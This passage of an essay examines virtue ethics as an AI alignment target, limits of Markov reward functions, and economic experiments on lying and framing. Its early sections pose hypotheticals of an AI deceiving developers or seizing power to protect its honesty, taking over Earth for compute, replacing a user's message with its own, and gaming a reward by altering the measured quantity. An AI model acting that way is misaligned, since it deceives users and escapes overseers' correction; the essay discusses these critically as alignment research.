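Grietzer's main argument is that learning agents repeat what has worked. If telling the truth earns an assistant trust and further chances to tell the truth, it becomes more truthful. If it lies for the sake of future honesty and the lie succeeds, it becomes more inclined to lie. Grietzer compares this to a democratic government that sets up a secret police to kill opponents of democracy, and increases the force's budget whenever it reports finding one. The police may grow until they distort the government's efforts to promote democracy.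 An AI that wanted to maximise its own lifetime transparency might likewise deceive its developers, or seize power over them, to stop them from making it less transparent later.

Not every quality could become natural in this way. Honesty could do so only if rewarding honest acts in some situations makes the agent more honest in new ones, and if honest acts build up enough useful resources to make up for the power the agent doesn't seek. Grietzer illustrates the need for resources with an actor who could become President of the United States and then attract great directors, or could start at a regional theatre and build a reputation by acting well. Starting at the theatre works because good acting earns what an actor needs. In the 2026 essay, he adds that the agent must always have some way to become more capable without becoming less honest, just as a kind engineering manager can keep improving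 without becoming ruthless. He suggests that a language model could supply the first ratings of acts.

These are claims about how training works, and Grietzer supports them with analogies, not experiments. In the 2023 post, he was agnostic about whether ordinary reinforcement would produce the two-part structure. His argument also depends on honesty being rewarded. If the people or programs that rate the assistant can't detect its lies, a successful lie earns as much trust as the truth, and the same process makes the assistant more dishonest.

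### Where doing mathematics ends

An AI that only wants to promote mathematics mathematically seems safe as long as we know what counts as doing mathematics. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. The same question applies to an AI mathematician that opens a programming console, searches for new papers or takes over the Earth for its computing power. If gathering resources counts as mathematics, the restriction to mathematical actions excludes very little.

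Grietzer thinks these questions are complicated but not meaningless. Practices may have natural boundaries, and what he calls *support practices*, such as coaching athletes or building offices for mathematicians, fall outside them. A couple's therapist helps with their relationship without being a party to it, and her work has its own standards. The parent's assistant is in a similar position. It can remind her that the neighbour minded her child, or find out when he is free for dinner. But if it discards her message and sends its own, it takes over the friendship it should be supporting. This explains what is wrong with the substitution, even if nobody discovers it, without appealing to any later harm.

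A good support practice could still be terrible for everyone else. In Grietzer's example, an AI marriage therapist on Mars looks after its couple very well, but harvests the Earth for computing power to do it. He replies that virtues such as kindness, respect and honesty apply to every practice, including support practices. No single virtue is enough, because an assistant that openly empties the neighbour's account to buy him flowers would still score high on honesty. Kindness or respect has to rule out the theft, and Grietzer defers the question of how the virtues fit together.

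### Whether a virtue can guide planning

A virtue may also be unsuited to driving an intelligent agent. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *is there instrumental convergence for virtues* points out that consequentialism provides a general way to turn intelligence into action, since an agent can predict each plan's outcome and choose the plan with the best one. The participant knows of no equivalent for virtue. We could program a loyal friend by writing a response to every situation it might face, but the work would grow with the number of situations.

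Another participant answers that Aristotle's virtuous person has practical wisdom, which includes knowing what will follow from an action. An agent might also use ordinary planning to serve a virtue, for instance by deciding that gratitude calls for a dinner, then searching both families' calendars for a free evening. A critic in the same discussion thinks this hides most of the difficulty, because if we knew how to keep the planning part working only for the virtue, we could probably use the same method to keep an AI working for us.

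Grietzer's utility function meets part of the objection, because an agent can search through plans and choose the one with the highest two-part score. But the score requires a rating for the honesty of each act, and the function provides no way to obtain one. A reader of *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* called the whole definition tautological. Grietzer replied that whether honesty promotes itself is a matter of fact, since more honest acts may or may not increase the honesty we can expect later. This reply answers the charge of circularity but still assumes that we have the ratings.

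Replacing these ratings with a measurable outcome can go badly wrong. In one example from the discussion, we want an agent to observe a quantity and report it accurately, so we reward it for keeping the gap between the report and the quantity small. The agent may then change the quantity to match its report. An assistant that reported a balance of $950 when the account held $1,000 could close the gap by spending $50, whereas an honest assistant would correct the report.

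*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Some participants in the discussion think that virtuous agents would do so too, since a more powerful agent can do more virtuous things. An AI devoted to equality might even impose it by force. The reply is that a virtuous agent acts well now rather than trying to maximise its future virtue. Grietzer's agent does both, but with the numbers above, even unlimited power could add less than 3 points to its score. It would therefore seize power only if doing so rated nearly as high as its other options, and a good measure of kindness or respect should rate it too low for that.

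### Virtues as a target for AI

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, recommends virtues for a different reason. In *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), he asks what values a company or government should give its AIs. AIs that pursue the best consequences have a reason to take power from people who disagree with them. AIs that follow fixed rules will be too strict in some situations and too permissive in others. AIs that obey their users will help some users harm other people. Ngo would rather have politicians with integrity, honour, kindness and a sense of duty, and he thinks these qualities are also promising for AIs.

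Ngo argues that virtues cover cases that rules miss. Someone with a rule against lying may still mislead people, whereas an honest person tries to be understood correctly. By this standard, the assistant's small compromise about the note looks worse than its 8.5 points suggest. He also expects an AI committed to honesty to be harder to talk into a white lie than one that weighs consequences each time.

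Ngo thinks people agree more about virtues than about most other values. Several commenters doubt that the agreement goes very deep. One asks whom a kind AI should be kind to and what a dutiful AI's duty would be to. Another points out that people who use the word "integrity" disagree widely about how to apply it. When someone asked how we would choose virtues for AIs without calculating consequences, Ngo suggested several methods, including keeping the processes that produced our present virtues and letting different users try different virtues. He also suggested reasoning about the consequences of each virtue, so outcomes still help to decide which virtues an AI should have, even if they don't decide each of its acts.

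Ngo's main concession is that virtues give an AI more freedom to decide what to do, which makes it harder to tell whether training has succeeded. The parent can search every note her assistant has sent for the words "for your time", but she can't find out by searching whether it has been thanking people graciously. Ngo answers that AIs will become harder to check in any case, so we may as well plan for it. That seems too quick, because a general difficulty doesn't justify choosing a target that makes it worse. He would do better to point out that the easier check can miss mistakes. An assistant with a rule against wage notes would pass every search even after the neighbour had come to prefer a wage.

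One commenter worries that an AI could also use the language of virtue to excuse itself, for example by calling an attack on an opponent "justice" because the opponent once broke his word. If the parent's assistant excused a wage note this way, she would need her own understanding of friendship to notice, and she could object only to the notes she had read.

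## What a reward function can and cannot represent

Grietzer and the consequentializers agree that some utility function fits almost any way of behaving, as long as the function can depend on everything the agent does. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually use a narrower kind of function, a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Some simple rules of politeness cannot be expressed as a Markov reward, and the proof takes only a few lines.

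Suppose the assistant greets two guests, first Ana and then Ben, and addresses each by first name or by title. Either form is fine if both guests get the same one, but a mismatch slights one of them. The state records only which guest the assistant is greeting. Let the reward be *a* for greeting Ana by first name and *b* for greeting her by title, and let it be *c* and *d* for greeting Ben in the same two ways. With a discount factor γ above 0, the four possible returns are:

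| Ana | Ben | Return |
|---|---|---|
| first name | first name | a + γc |
| title | title | b + γd |
| first name | title | a + γd |
| title | first name | b + γc |

The rule requires each of the first two returns to be higher than each of the last two, so the first two must also have the higher sum. But both pairs add up to a + b + γ(c + d), so no values of a, b, c and d satisfy the rule. Using Ben's first name instead of his title changes the return by γ(c − d), whatever the assistant called Ana. The rule requires that difference to be positive if the assistant used Ana's first name and negative if it used her title.

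If the state also records the greeting Ana received, the designer can give a reward of 1 for greeting Ben in the same form and 0 for everything else. Both matched pairs then have a return of γ, and both mismatched pairs have a return of 0. "Good evening, Dr Okafor" is polite on its own and seems cold only next to "Hi, Ana", so a reward can't score it properly without a record of both greetings.

### Which tasks have a reward

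Abel and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and they let the designer, Alice, define her task in any of three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, such as the two that greet both guests alike
- a partial ordering of policies, which might put two first names at the top, two titles below that and the mismatches at the bottom
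- a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length, which lets her care about how the agent reached a goal and how long it took

For each kind of task, they prove that in at least one environment there is a task with no Markov reward. Their counterexample reverses the requirement in the greeting example, so that the agent has two actions and must take a different one in each of two states. No Markov reward works even if Alice may also choose the discount factor, or how actions lead from one state to the next. Another such task is to pick any direction on a grid and keep to it, when the state records only the agent's position.

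Sometimes a suitable reward function exists only if Alice relaxes her standard. Suppose she accepts every pair of greetings except two titles, which she finds stuffy. If the three acceptable pairs must tie for best, a first name and a title must earn the same reward in each position, so two titles tie with them as well. If each acceptable pair only has to beat two titles, she can give a reward of 1 for every first name and 0 for every title. Without discounting, two first names then return 2, each mixed pair returns 1, and two titles return 0. But an agent that maximises its return will always use two first names, even though Alice also accepts the mixed pairs.

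Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. For each policy π, it computes ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that π takes action *a* in state *s*. The policy's expected return is the sum over all states and actions

V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) × R(s, a)

The rewards R(s, a) are the only unknowns, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality. The algorithm uses linear programming to find the reward that maximizes the margin between acceptable and unacceptable policies, and outputs that reward if the margin is above zero. For the matching rule, the largest possible margin is zero, so the algorithm outputs no reward. The method is fast partly because it compares the acceptable policies only with those that differ from one of them in a single state.

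Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that the algorithm can show when a state records too little for the task. The algorithm doesn't identify the missing fact, so a designer would still have to notice that Ben cares how the assistant greeted Ana.

To estimate how common these failures are, Abel and colleagues generated small environments, usually with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Such an environment has 81 policies. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the algorithm on each set. In nearly all settings, some sets could not be represented by any reward function. The share that could be represented fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in a set became less alike. These trends may be specific to the environments, and a random set of policies is not much like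 a task anyone wants done. The experiment shows that failures also occur outside contrived cases, but it doesn't measure how often they affect social rules.

A second experiment used a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, they chose a safe sideways move and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs, a standard learning method quickly found one of these policies when it used the algorithm's reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. So a Markov reward can teach an agent to reach a goal in a particular way, provided that single steps show whether the agent is acting that way.

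### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can understand all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as preferences among histories and among gambles that could lead to different histories. They assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some time on, the gamble it produces is always at least as good.

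They then prove that a Markov reward fits the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Completeness, which rules out unranked pairs, and transitivity, which rules out cycles, are familiar from Maurice's holidays, though here they apply to gambles. The other three are:

- *Independence*: A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C as the alternative in both gambles.
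- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step *t* in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee a utility function *u* whose expected value ranks the gambles correctly. The fifth lets us split that utility into a reward for each step and the value of what follows:

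u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The discount here can vary from step to step, but that doesn't help with the greeting. Under the fifth condition, a first step can shrink or remove the difference between two futures but can't reverse it, whereas changing Ana's greeting reverses which greeting is better for Ben. Bowling and colleagues trace the counterexample from Abel and colleagues to the same condition, and cite later work that repairs it by constructing a richer state.

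### Conditions that meaning can break

Many acts get their meaning from what they respond to. An apology is better than silence after an insult, but worse than silence after a kindness, when it would confuse people. Thanking, forgiving and keeping a promise depend on earlier events in the same way. If a step consists of only the latest act, preferences about any of these can violate the fifth condition. This condition is the easiest to restore, because the designer can add the earlier event to the state.

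Adding more facts doesn't help with completeness. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan warn in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a goal written as a Markov reward must obey all five conditions, even if they don't suit it. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length. If telling the neighbour the truth would betray the daughter's confidence, the parent may have no ranking between honesty towards him and loyalty to her. A designer could give both options the same number, but then any small improvement to one would decide the choice, as the wine did between the dinner and the drawing.

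Independence fails if the parent's coin toss between the gift and the wage is worse than either note. It also fails for some limits on averages. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, a curt note saves the parent an hour and loses a point of goodwill, while a warm note saves no time and gains a point. She wants to save as much time as possible without losing goodwill on average. She prefers an even chance of either note, which saves half an hour on average and leaves average goodwill unchanged, to a certain curt note, which breaks her limit, or a certain warm note, which saves no time.

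If each of these options is replaced with a coin toss between it and a warm note, the toss that includes the curt option saves half an hour on average and no longer loses goodwill. The other toss saves only a quarter of an hour on average, so her preference switches to the first toss.

An absolute prohibition violates continuity. Suppose the parent would accept no chance of insulting her neighbour, however small, in return for some minor benefit. Continuity requires some chance of insult at which she would be indifferent between taking the gamble and forgoing the benefit, and no such chance exists. Ranking outcomes by insult first can express her view, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for such *lexicographic* objectives. A very large penalty for insult will often produce the same behaviour, so this failure may matter more to a moral theorist than to a designer.

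Bowling and colleagues also assume that policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. This assumption excludes another kind of counterexample from Abel and colleagues, in which Alice cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Someone who values character might care about that too. Suppose two assistants behave identically for years, but one would have replaced the parent's message with its own if she had ever dictated one. She could reasonably prefer the other assistant. A reward for what actually happens can't express this preference, but a designer can create test situations that reveal the difference.

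### Other ways to write down a goal

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and a reward function gets its meaning from the preferences among policies that it produces. Two reward functions can therefore express the same goal, as two sentences can describe the same event. But small changes to a reward can change the goal. Suppose a designer rewards the assistant whenever the neighbour's mood improves. If an insult lowers his mood from 3 to 1 and an apology restores it, the assistant gains 2 points every time it insults him and apologises. Subtracting points when his mood falls removes this gain.

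Abel and Ho list several languages for goals that can express more than a Markov reward can: constrained objectives, which would allow the parent's limit on lost goodwill; lexicographic objectives; temporal logic, which can state rules about the order of events; and programs that compute rewards. Their informal summary of the 2021 theorem is too strong because it implies that every finite environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. The theorem states only that some environments have such tasks. An environment with one state and two actions has none, because every set of acceptable policies there can be expressed by a Markov reward.

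More expressive rewards may not help if the method of fitting them is at fault. Developers often fit a reward to several people's judgments by minimising a measure of disagreement. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that many such methods can violate Pareto optimality, the requirement that the reward respect any preference everybody shares. Replacing simple linear rewards with polynomials of any fixed degree, or with small neural networks of any fixed width, doesn't remove the problem. For polynomials, three people are enough, so a fitted reward could rank a wage above a gift even though all three preferred the gift.

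*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem by Bowling and colleagues, but argues that open-ended evolution involves a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis was not meant to capture. A practice in MacIntyre's sense raises a similar difficulty, because the theorem assumes fixed preferences and the members of a practice revise their idea of excellence as they go.

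### What the state has to carry

A designer who keeps to Markov rewards can still handle many cases by enlarging the state. The state has to include the conventions in force and the past acts that a present act responds to. Where an act's meaning depends on the options available, as with the payment app's labels, the state has to include those options too.

Abel and colleagues use a small example to show why conventions matter. The agent must take one action in one state and another action in a second state. In one environment, the first action keeps the agent where it is and the second moves it to the other state. In another environment, these effects are swapped. For each environment, there is a reward on states that produces the right behaviour, but no single reward on states works in both. Adding a record of the current environment to the state would solve the problem.

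Each detail added to the state multiplies the number of states. Suppose an assistant deals with ten kinds of situation. If the state must also record which of five earlier events the assistant is responding to, which of three customs applies and which of seven menus it faces, there are 10 × 5 × 3 × 7 = 1,050 states. Over 2,100 messages, the assistant would meet each of the original ten states 210 times on average, but each of the new ones only twice. Learners that generalise between similar states need fewer examples of each. But they may generalise badly, since a wage note to a friend is almost identical to one to a childminder, even though the difference in recipient matters.

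The state can often be much smaller than the full history. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest memory that certain tasks with a fixed end require. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every plan for what comes next, and remain equivalent after any further step they share. For example, suppose the assistant greets twenty guests, each by first name or by title, and all that matters is whether everyone gets the same form. Before the last greeting there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible histories, which merge into three groups: all first names so far, all titles so far, and already mixed.

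A *reward machine* can keep this kind of memory. It is a simple automaton that changes state when certain events occur and gives rewards that depend on that state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the automaton stores just enough history to make a history-dependent reward Markov, so standard learning algorithms work. The paper also extends the method to noisy rewards, which would suit a neighbour whose reactions vary.

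An ordinary reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't count without limit. For example, it can't check whether two families have done each other the same number of favours if the difference could grow indefinitely. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds counting, along with rules that depend on past observations.

Reward machines react to events such as "greeted by first name", which a program must first recognise in the raw data. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), most methods of this kind use a *labelling function* for this. A first name is easy to recognise, but in the $50 example the function would have to detect whether a note treats the neighbour as hired help. The designer therefore has to answer the hardest part of the question about meaning before the reward machine can work.

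The memory can also be held by someone other than the agent. Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to depend on what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent can see. A judge who remembers Ana's greeting can reward the assistant for matching it. An assistant with no memory can then learn to use first names with everyone. It would go wrong only when it had to adapt, for instance if the host had already introduced Ana by her title.

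### Whether a reward over histories rules anything out

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the fifth condition is no longer necessary. Given any utility function *u* over histories, with *u* set to 0 before anything has happened, the designer can pay the agent for the change in utility at each step:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the complete history. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially for any preferences that meet the first four conditions.

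In the greeting example, there are 24 ways to rank the four pairs of greetings without ties. A Markov reward on the original state can produce only eight of them, because the opposite of the best pair must come last. If two first names are best, for example, two titles must be worst. A reward on histories can produce all 24, so one would fit the parent's ranking whatever it was.

Markov rewards are no better at explaining a single pattern of behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal under some reward function, such as one that penalises every action the policy never takes. An assistant that insults everybody is optimal under a reward for insults. But no Markov reward can represent some rankings of several policies. In one small environment the paper examines, only six of 12 possible strict rankings have a reward, counting rankings that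 differ only by a symmetry as the same. So the claim that a Markov reward fits someone's goal is informative when we know how she ranks different behaviours, but conveys very little when we have only watched her act.

One way to give a reward on histories more content is to favour short descriptions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) discusses a definition by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which weighs a utility function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. The rule "Greet everyone as you greeted the first guest" takes a much shorter program than a table with an arbitrary score for each of the 1,048,576 ways of greeting twenty guests. Kosoy's definition captures why the table seems empty, but applying it exactly would require a search through all possible utility functions.

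*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead starts with a stated utility function and measures how well it predicts what the agent does. An assistant that greets people at random gets a low score for the goal of matching, even if some other function fits its behaviour perfectly. An assistant that always mismatches gets the same score as one that always matches, because neither pattern looks random. The paper suggests giving negative scores to agents that do worse than chance.

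Rewards on histories can fit anything, but this is less of a problem for a designer, who wants to be able to express whatever rule she has in mind. Her difficulty is with histories she hasn't considered. Suppose she has scored every way of greeting twenty guests, and a twenty-first asks the assistant to call her Dr Okafor. The assistant has used first names all evening, so the pattern in the scores favours "Hi, Ngozi". Greeting this guest like the others would now slight her, but the scores don't cover her request.

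## How people respond when payoffs stay the same and descriptions change

A designer can find out what people tend to respond to, even without foreseeing how each person will react. Economists study this with simple games played for real money, in which they keep the payoffs fixed and change something else, such as the names of the options, the alternatives on offer, or whether a player has to lie to get the money. If players then choose differently, they must care about more than who ends up with how much.

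In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (2024), Capraro, Halpern and Perc review these experiments and conclude that no utility function over monetary payoffs fits them all. They call such a function "outcome-based", but "payoff-based" is clearer, because an outcome can include more than money.

A payoff-based function need not be selfish. In the *dictator game*, one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Many people give something, and half is a common choice. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike inequality. For two players, the first player's utility is

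U = x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

where x₁ and x₂ are the payoffs, α measures how much she minds having less than the other player, and β measures how much she minds having more. If β is 0.6 and she has $10 to divide, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and an even split is worth 5, so she splits it. Capraro and colleagues accept that functions of this kind explain ordinary generosity. Their case rests on experiments in which the payoffs are the same and behaviour differs.

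### The same money, with and without a lie

In *Deception* (2005), Gneezy paired students as senders and receivers. Only the sender knew how two options would divide the money. The sender told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then picked one. Receivers never learned what the other option would have paid. Gneezy also had other students choose directly between the same two divisions, to see how many preferred the selfish one when it didn't require a lie.

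| Honest option (sender, receiver) | Selfish option (sender, receiver) | Chose the selfish option when no lie was needed | Lied to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 66% | 36% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 42% | 17% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 90% | 52% |

If students cared only about the money, the last two columns would be roughly equal in every row. Instead, many students who would have taken the selfish division wouldn't lie for it. Some senders could look honest while trying to deceive, by telling the truth when they expected the receiver to disbelieve them. But about four in five of Gneezy's senders expected the receiver to follow their message.

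Gneezy also noticed that senders lied less when the lie cost the receiver $10 than when it cost $1, and more when they stood to gain $10. He took this to mean that people weigh a lie against its consequences. In *Would I lie to you?*, Hurkens and Kartik (2008) proposed a simpler explanation, that some people may never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. The share who lie should then be a constant fraction of the share who want the selfish division. In the three rows that fraction is 55, 40 and 58 per cent, and they show that the data are consistent with a single underlying rate. They couldn't reject the explanation with their own new experiments either.

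Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, do reject the hypothesis that people divide into one group that cares only about consequences and another that cares only about being honest. They varied how much money people lost by being honest, and found that the amount people would give up to tell the truth differed between people and, for the same person, between situations. If Hurkens and Kartik were right, a designer setting a penalty for lying would find that some users want an infinite penalty and others want none. Gibson and colleagues' result suggests finite penalties that vary with the situation, which are harder to estimate.

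Many people avoid lying even when the lie wouldn't hurt another participant. In another common experiment, participants roll a die under a cup and report the number, and the experimenter pays them more for higher numbers. No one else sees the roll, so the experimenter can't identify individual liars and can only compare all the reports with what fair dice would produce. Many participants still report low numbers, even though they could earn more by lying.

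### What else was on offer

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) added options to take money without changing the payoffs of the existing options. Both students in a pair received $5, and the dictator received another $5, any part of which she could give to her partner in steps of 50 cents. In this baseline, 17 of 24 dictators gave something. List then let other dictators either give as before or take $1 from their partner. Only 16 of 46 gave anything, although giving cost the same as before. When dictators could take up to $5, 5 of 50 gave.

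Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows why this is a problem for payoff-based utility. Suppose a dictator with β = 0.6 starts with $10 and the other player starts with $5. Giving $2.50 leaves both with $7.50 and is worth 7.5 to her. Giving nothing is worth 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 7, and taking $1 is worth 11 − 0.6 × 7 = 6.8. She should give $2.50 whether or not she is allowed to take $1, because taking it is the worst of the three options.

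If people rank options by payoffs alone, adding an option can only draw people to that option. Some dictators who used to give might now take $1, but none should switch from giving to just keeping their own money, so the share who neither give nor take can't rise. In List's experiment, about a fifth of the dictators took the dollar, and the share who neither gave nor took rose from 29 per cent to about 45 per cent. The baseline had only 24 people, so this rise could be chance, and the fall in giving is the firmer result. But Capraro and colleagues cite similar results from Bardsley (2008) and Cappelen and colleagues (2013).

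List thinks people infer from the options which social norm applies. In the usual game, giving nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do, and an authority figure who has just handed her money is asking whether she would like to share it. When she can also take a dollar, giving nothing looks like restraint. List calls this interpretation speculative and says his experiment can't identify the mechanism. The source of the money also seems to matter. In another version, both students had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour, and two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took.

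The alternatives also affect how people judge someone else's act. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers to divide a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, gave the proposer ten points and only two possible offers. One was always to keep eight and give two, and the other varied. Responders rejected the 8/2 offer at these rates:

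| The proposer could instead have offered | Rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5 for each | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 27% |
| nothing different (8/2 was the only offer) | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the responder | 9% |

In every row, accepting gives the proposer eight points and the responder two, and rejecting gives both nothing, so a utility function based only on payoffs predicts the same response each time. The responders seem to have rejected greed more than inequality. A proposer who offers 8/2 instead of an even split shows greed, like the person who takes the largest slice in Sen's cake example, whereas the same offer is considerate when the alternative was to keep everything. But 18 per cent rejected the offer even when the proposer had no choice, so some people mind the unequal payoffs themselves. An accurate model would have to include both the inequality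 and what the offer shows about the proposer.

Some people will also pay to avoid being asked to share. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave dictators $10 to divide with a recipient, but let them leave the game with $9 instead, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never hear about the game. A substantial minority left. This is hard to explain by payoffs, since a selfish dictator could have kept $10 and a generous one could have kept $9 and given $1. Almost nobody paid to leave when the recipient wouldn't have learned about the game anyway.

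Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) overrode the dictator's choice with some probability and gave the recipient a small fixed amount instead. Many dictators then chose exactly that amount, because the recipient couldn't tell whether the dictator or chance was responsible. In both studies, the dictators seem to have cared what their choice would make someone think of them.

### Changing only the words

Changing the names of games and options is a purer test of whether people respond to wording than changing the alternatives on a menu, because the alternatives are part of the situation.

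In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) told some Stanford students that this game was called the "Community Game" and others that it was called the "Wall Street Game". In the first round, about two thirds cooperated in the "Community Game" and about one third in the "Wall Street Game". People who knew the players had predicted a much smaller effect, and the name mattered more than the players' reputations for cooperating.

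In the *trade-off game*, one person chooses between two ways of paying herself and two other people. One option gives everyone the same amount, and the other produces a larger total but divides it unequally. Capraro and Rand (2018) and Tappin and Capraro (2018) found that relabelling the options changed people's choices, which would not have happened if those people had settled views about equality and efficiency. More people chose the larger total when the instructions called it "more generous" and the equal division "less generous", and more chose the equal division when the instructions called it "more fair".

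Loaded words affect other games too. Responders in the ultimatum game turn down more offers when the instructions call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff". Players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate at different rates when the choices are labeled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" than when they are labeled A and B.

One well-known wording effect has not held up. In the "take" frame of the dictator game, the recipient starts with all or half of the money, and the dictator decides how much to take. The possible final divisions can be the same as in the ordinary game, unlike in List's experiment, where taking was an extra option that changed the possible payoffs. Two studies found that dictators left the recipient with more money in the take frame, but Capraro and colleagues list four others that found no such effect. The null results suggest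 that describing a transfer as taking rather than giving doesn't reliably change what people think they are doing. Words that already contain a moral judgment, such as "steal" or "fair", change this more reliably.

### Whether labels change preferences or beliefs

A defender of payoff-based utility can say that a game's name changes only what players expect of each other. Suppose I like to cooperate with people who cooperate and dislike being exploited. If the name "Community Game" makes me expect you to cooperate, I will cooperate too, though my preferences over payoffs haven't changed.

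*Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a game's name affects cooperation by changing what players expect of each other. Calling the game the "Community Game" rather than the "Stock Market Game" increased cooperation when both players chose at once, but not when only one player had a choice, or when one player moved first and the other could see the move. In those last two versions, a player has less need to guess what the other will do, so the result supports the explanation based on expectations. That explanation seems convincing for the prisoner's dilemma, which makes the most famous example of a label effect poor evidence that people care about labels.

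The explanation doesn't apply to the trade-off game, because nobody else makes a choice that the decision-maker could predict. It doesn't apply to the die under the cup either. In the ultimatum game with limited offers, the responder has already seen the proposal, so she isn't guessing what the proposer will do. She may be inferring what sort of person the proposer is, but a payoff-based function can't represent that.

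Confusion is unlikely to explain ordinary generosity in these experiments, though some suspect it does. Capraro and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 dictators who gave away 30.8 per cent on average, even though all of them had correctly answered a question about which choice would earn them the most money. Confusion also doesn't explain why students who understood Gneezy's two divisions wouldn't lie to get the one they preferred.

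A better objection to the relabelled trade-off game is that participants may be confused. A participant in a hurry might read "more fair" and not compare the payoffs, or might infer that the experimenter wants her to choose that option. To test this, experimenters could show people both sets of labels and ask them to choose again. Anyone who had only misread the options should then settle on one answer. Someone who still wanted the equal division when it was labelled "more fair" and the larger total when it was labelled "more generous" would have a preference that violates extensionality, though she might also simply have no firm view about equality and efficiency.

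### Measuring what a community finds appropriate

Economists can only say that norms explain these results if they measure norms separately from the behaviour they want to explain. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) describe a game to one group of people and ask them to rate each possible action from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. The raters earn money if their answer matches the group's most common answer, so they have a reason to report what they think most others would say rather than what makes them look generous.

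Their raters judged an even split the most appropriate choice in a dictator game. Keeping everything was far less appropriate in the ordinary game than in one where the dictator could also take money. Leaving the game was much less inappropriate than staying and keeping the money. Ratings like these can enter a utility function directly:

U(a) = V(money from a) + γ × N(a)

N(a) is the appropriateness of the act, V is the value of the money, and γ measures how much the person cares about norms. For List's game, suppose the money counts at face value, γ is 2, and appropriateness runs from −1 to 1. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

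| | Money | N without taking | Utility | N with taking | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $2.50 | $7.50 | 0.9 | 9.3 | 0.9 | 9.3 |
| Give nothing | $10 | −0.8 | 8.4 | −0.2 | 9.6 |
| Take $1 | $11 | not offered | | −0.9 | 9.2 |

The dictator gives $2.50 in the baseline. When she can also take a dollar, she keeps her $10 and neither gives nor takes anything, a pattern that payoffs alone can't produce.

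People differ in how much they care about norms. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016) measured this with a task that involved no other players. Participants walked a stick figure across a screen past five red lights, and lost money for every second they waited for green. Those who waited longer also gave more in the dictator game and contributed more to a group fund.

The method measures what people think their community would say. It can't show that the community is right. On the street that always pays the immigrant family for favours, raters might well call the wage note appropriate. People also have *personal norms*, their own convictions about right and wrong, which may differ from local opinion. In experiments discussed in *Human behaviour through a LENS* (Capraro, 2025), personal norms predicted choices better than perceived social norms when nobody was watching, but social norms mattered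 about as much as personal ones when players chose in public. Some reminders of norms had no effect on honesty, and in one task where participants could overpay themselves for work, an appeal to their personal norms made them more self-serving.

### Utility over language

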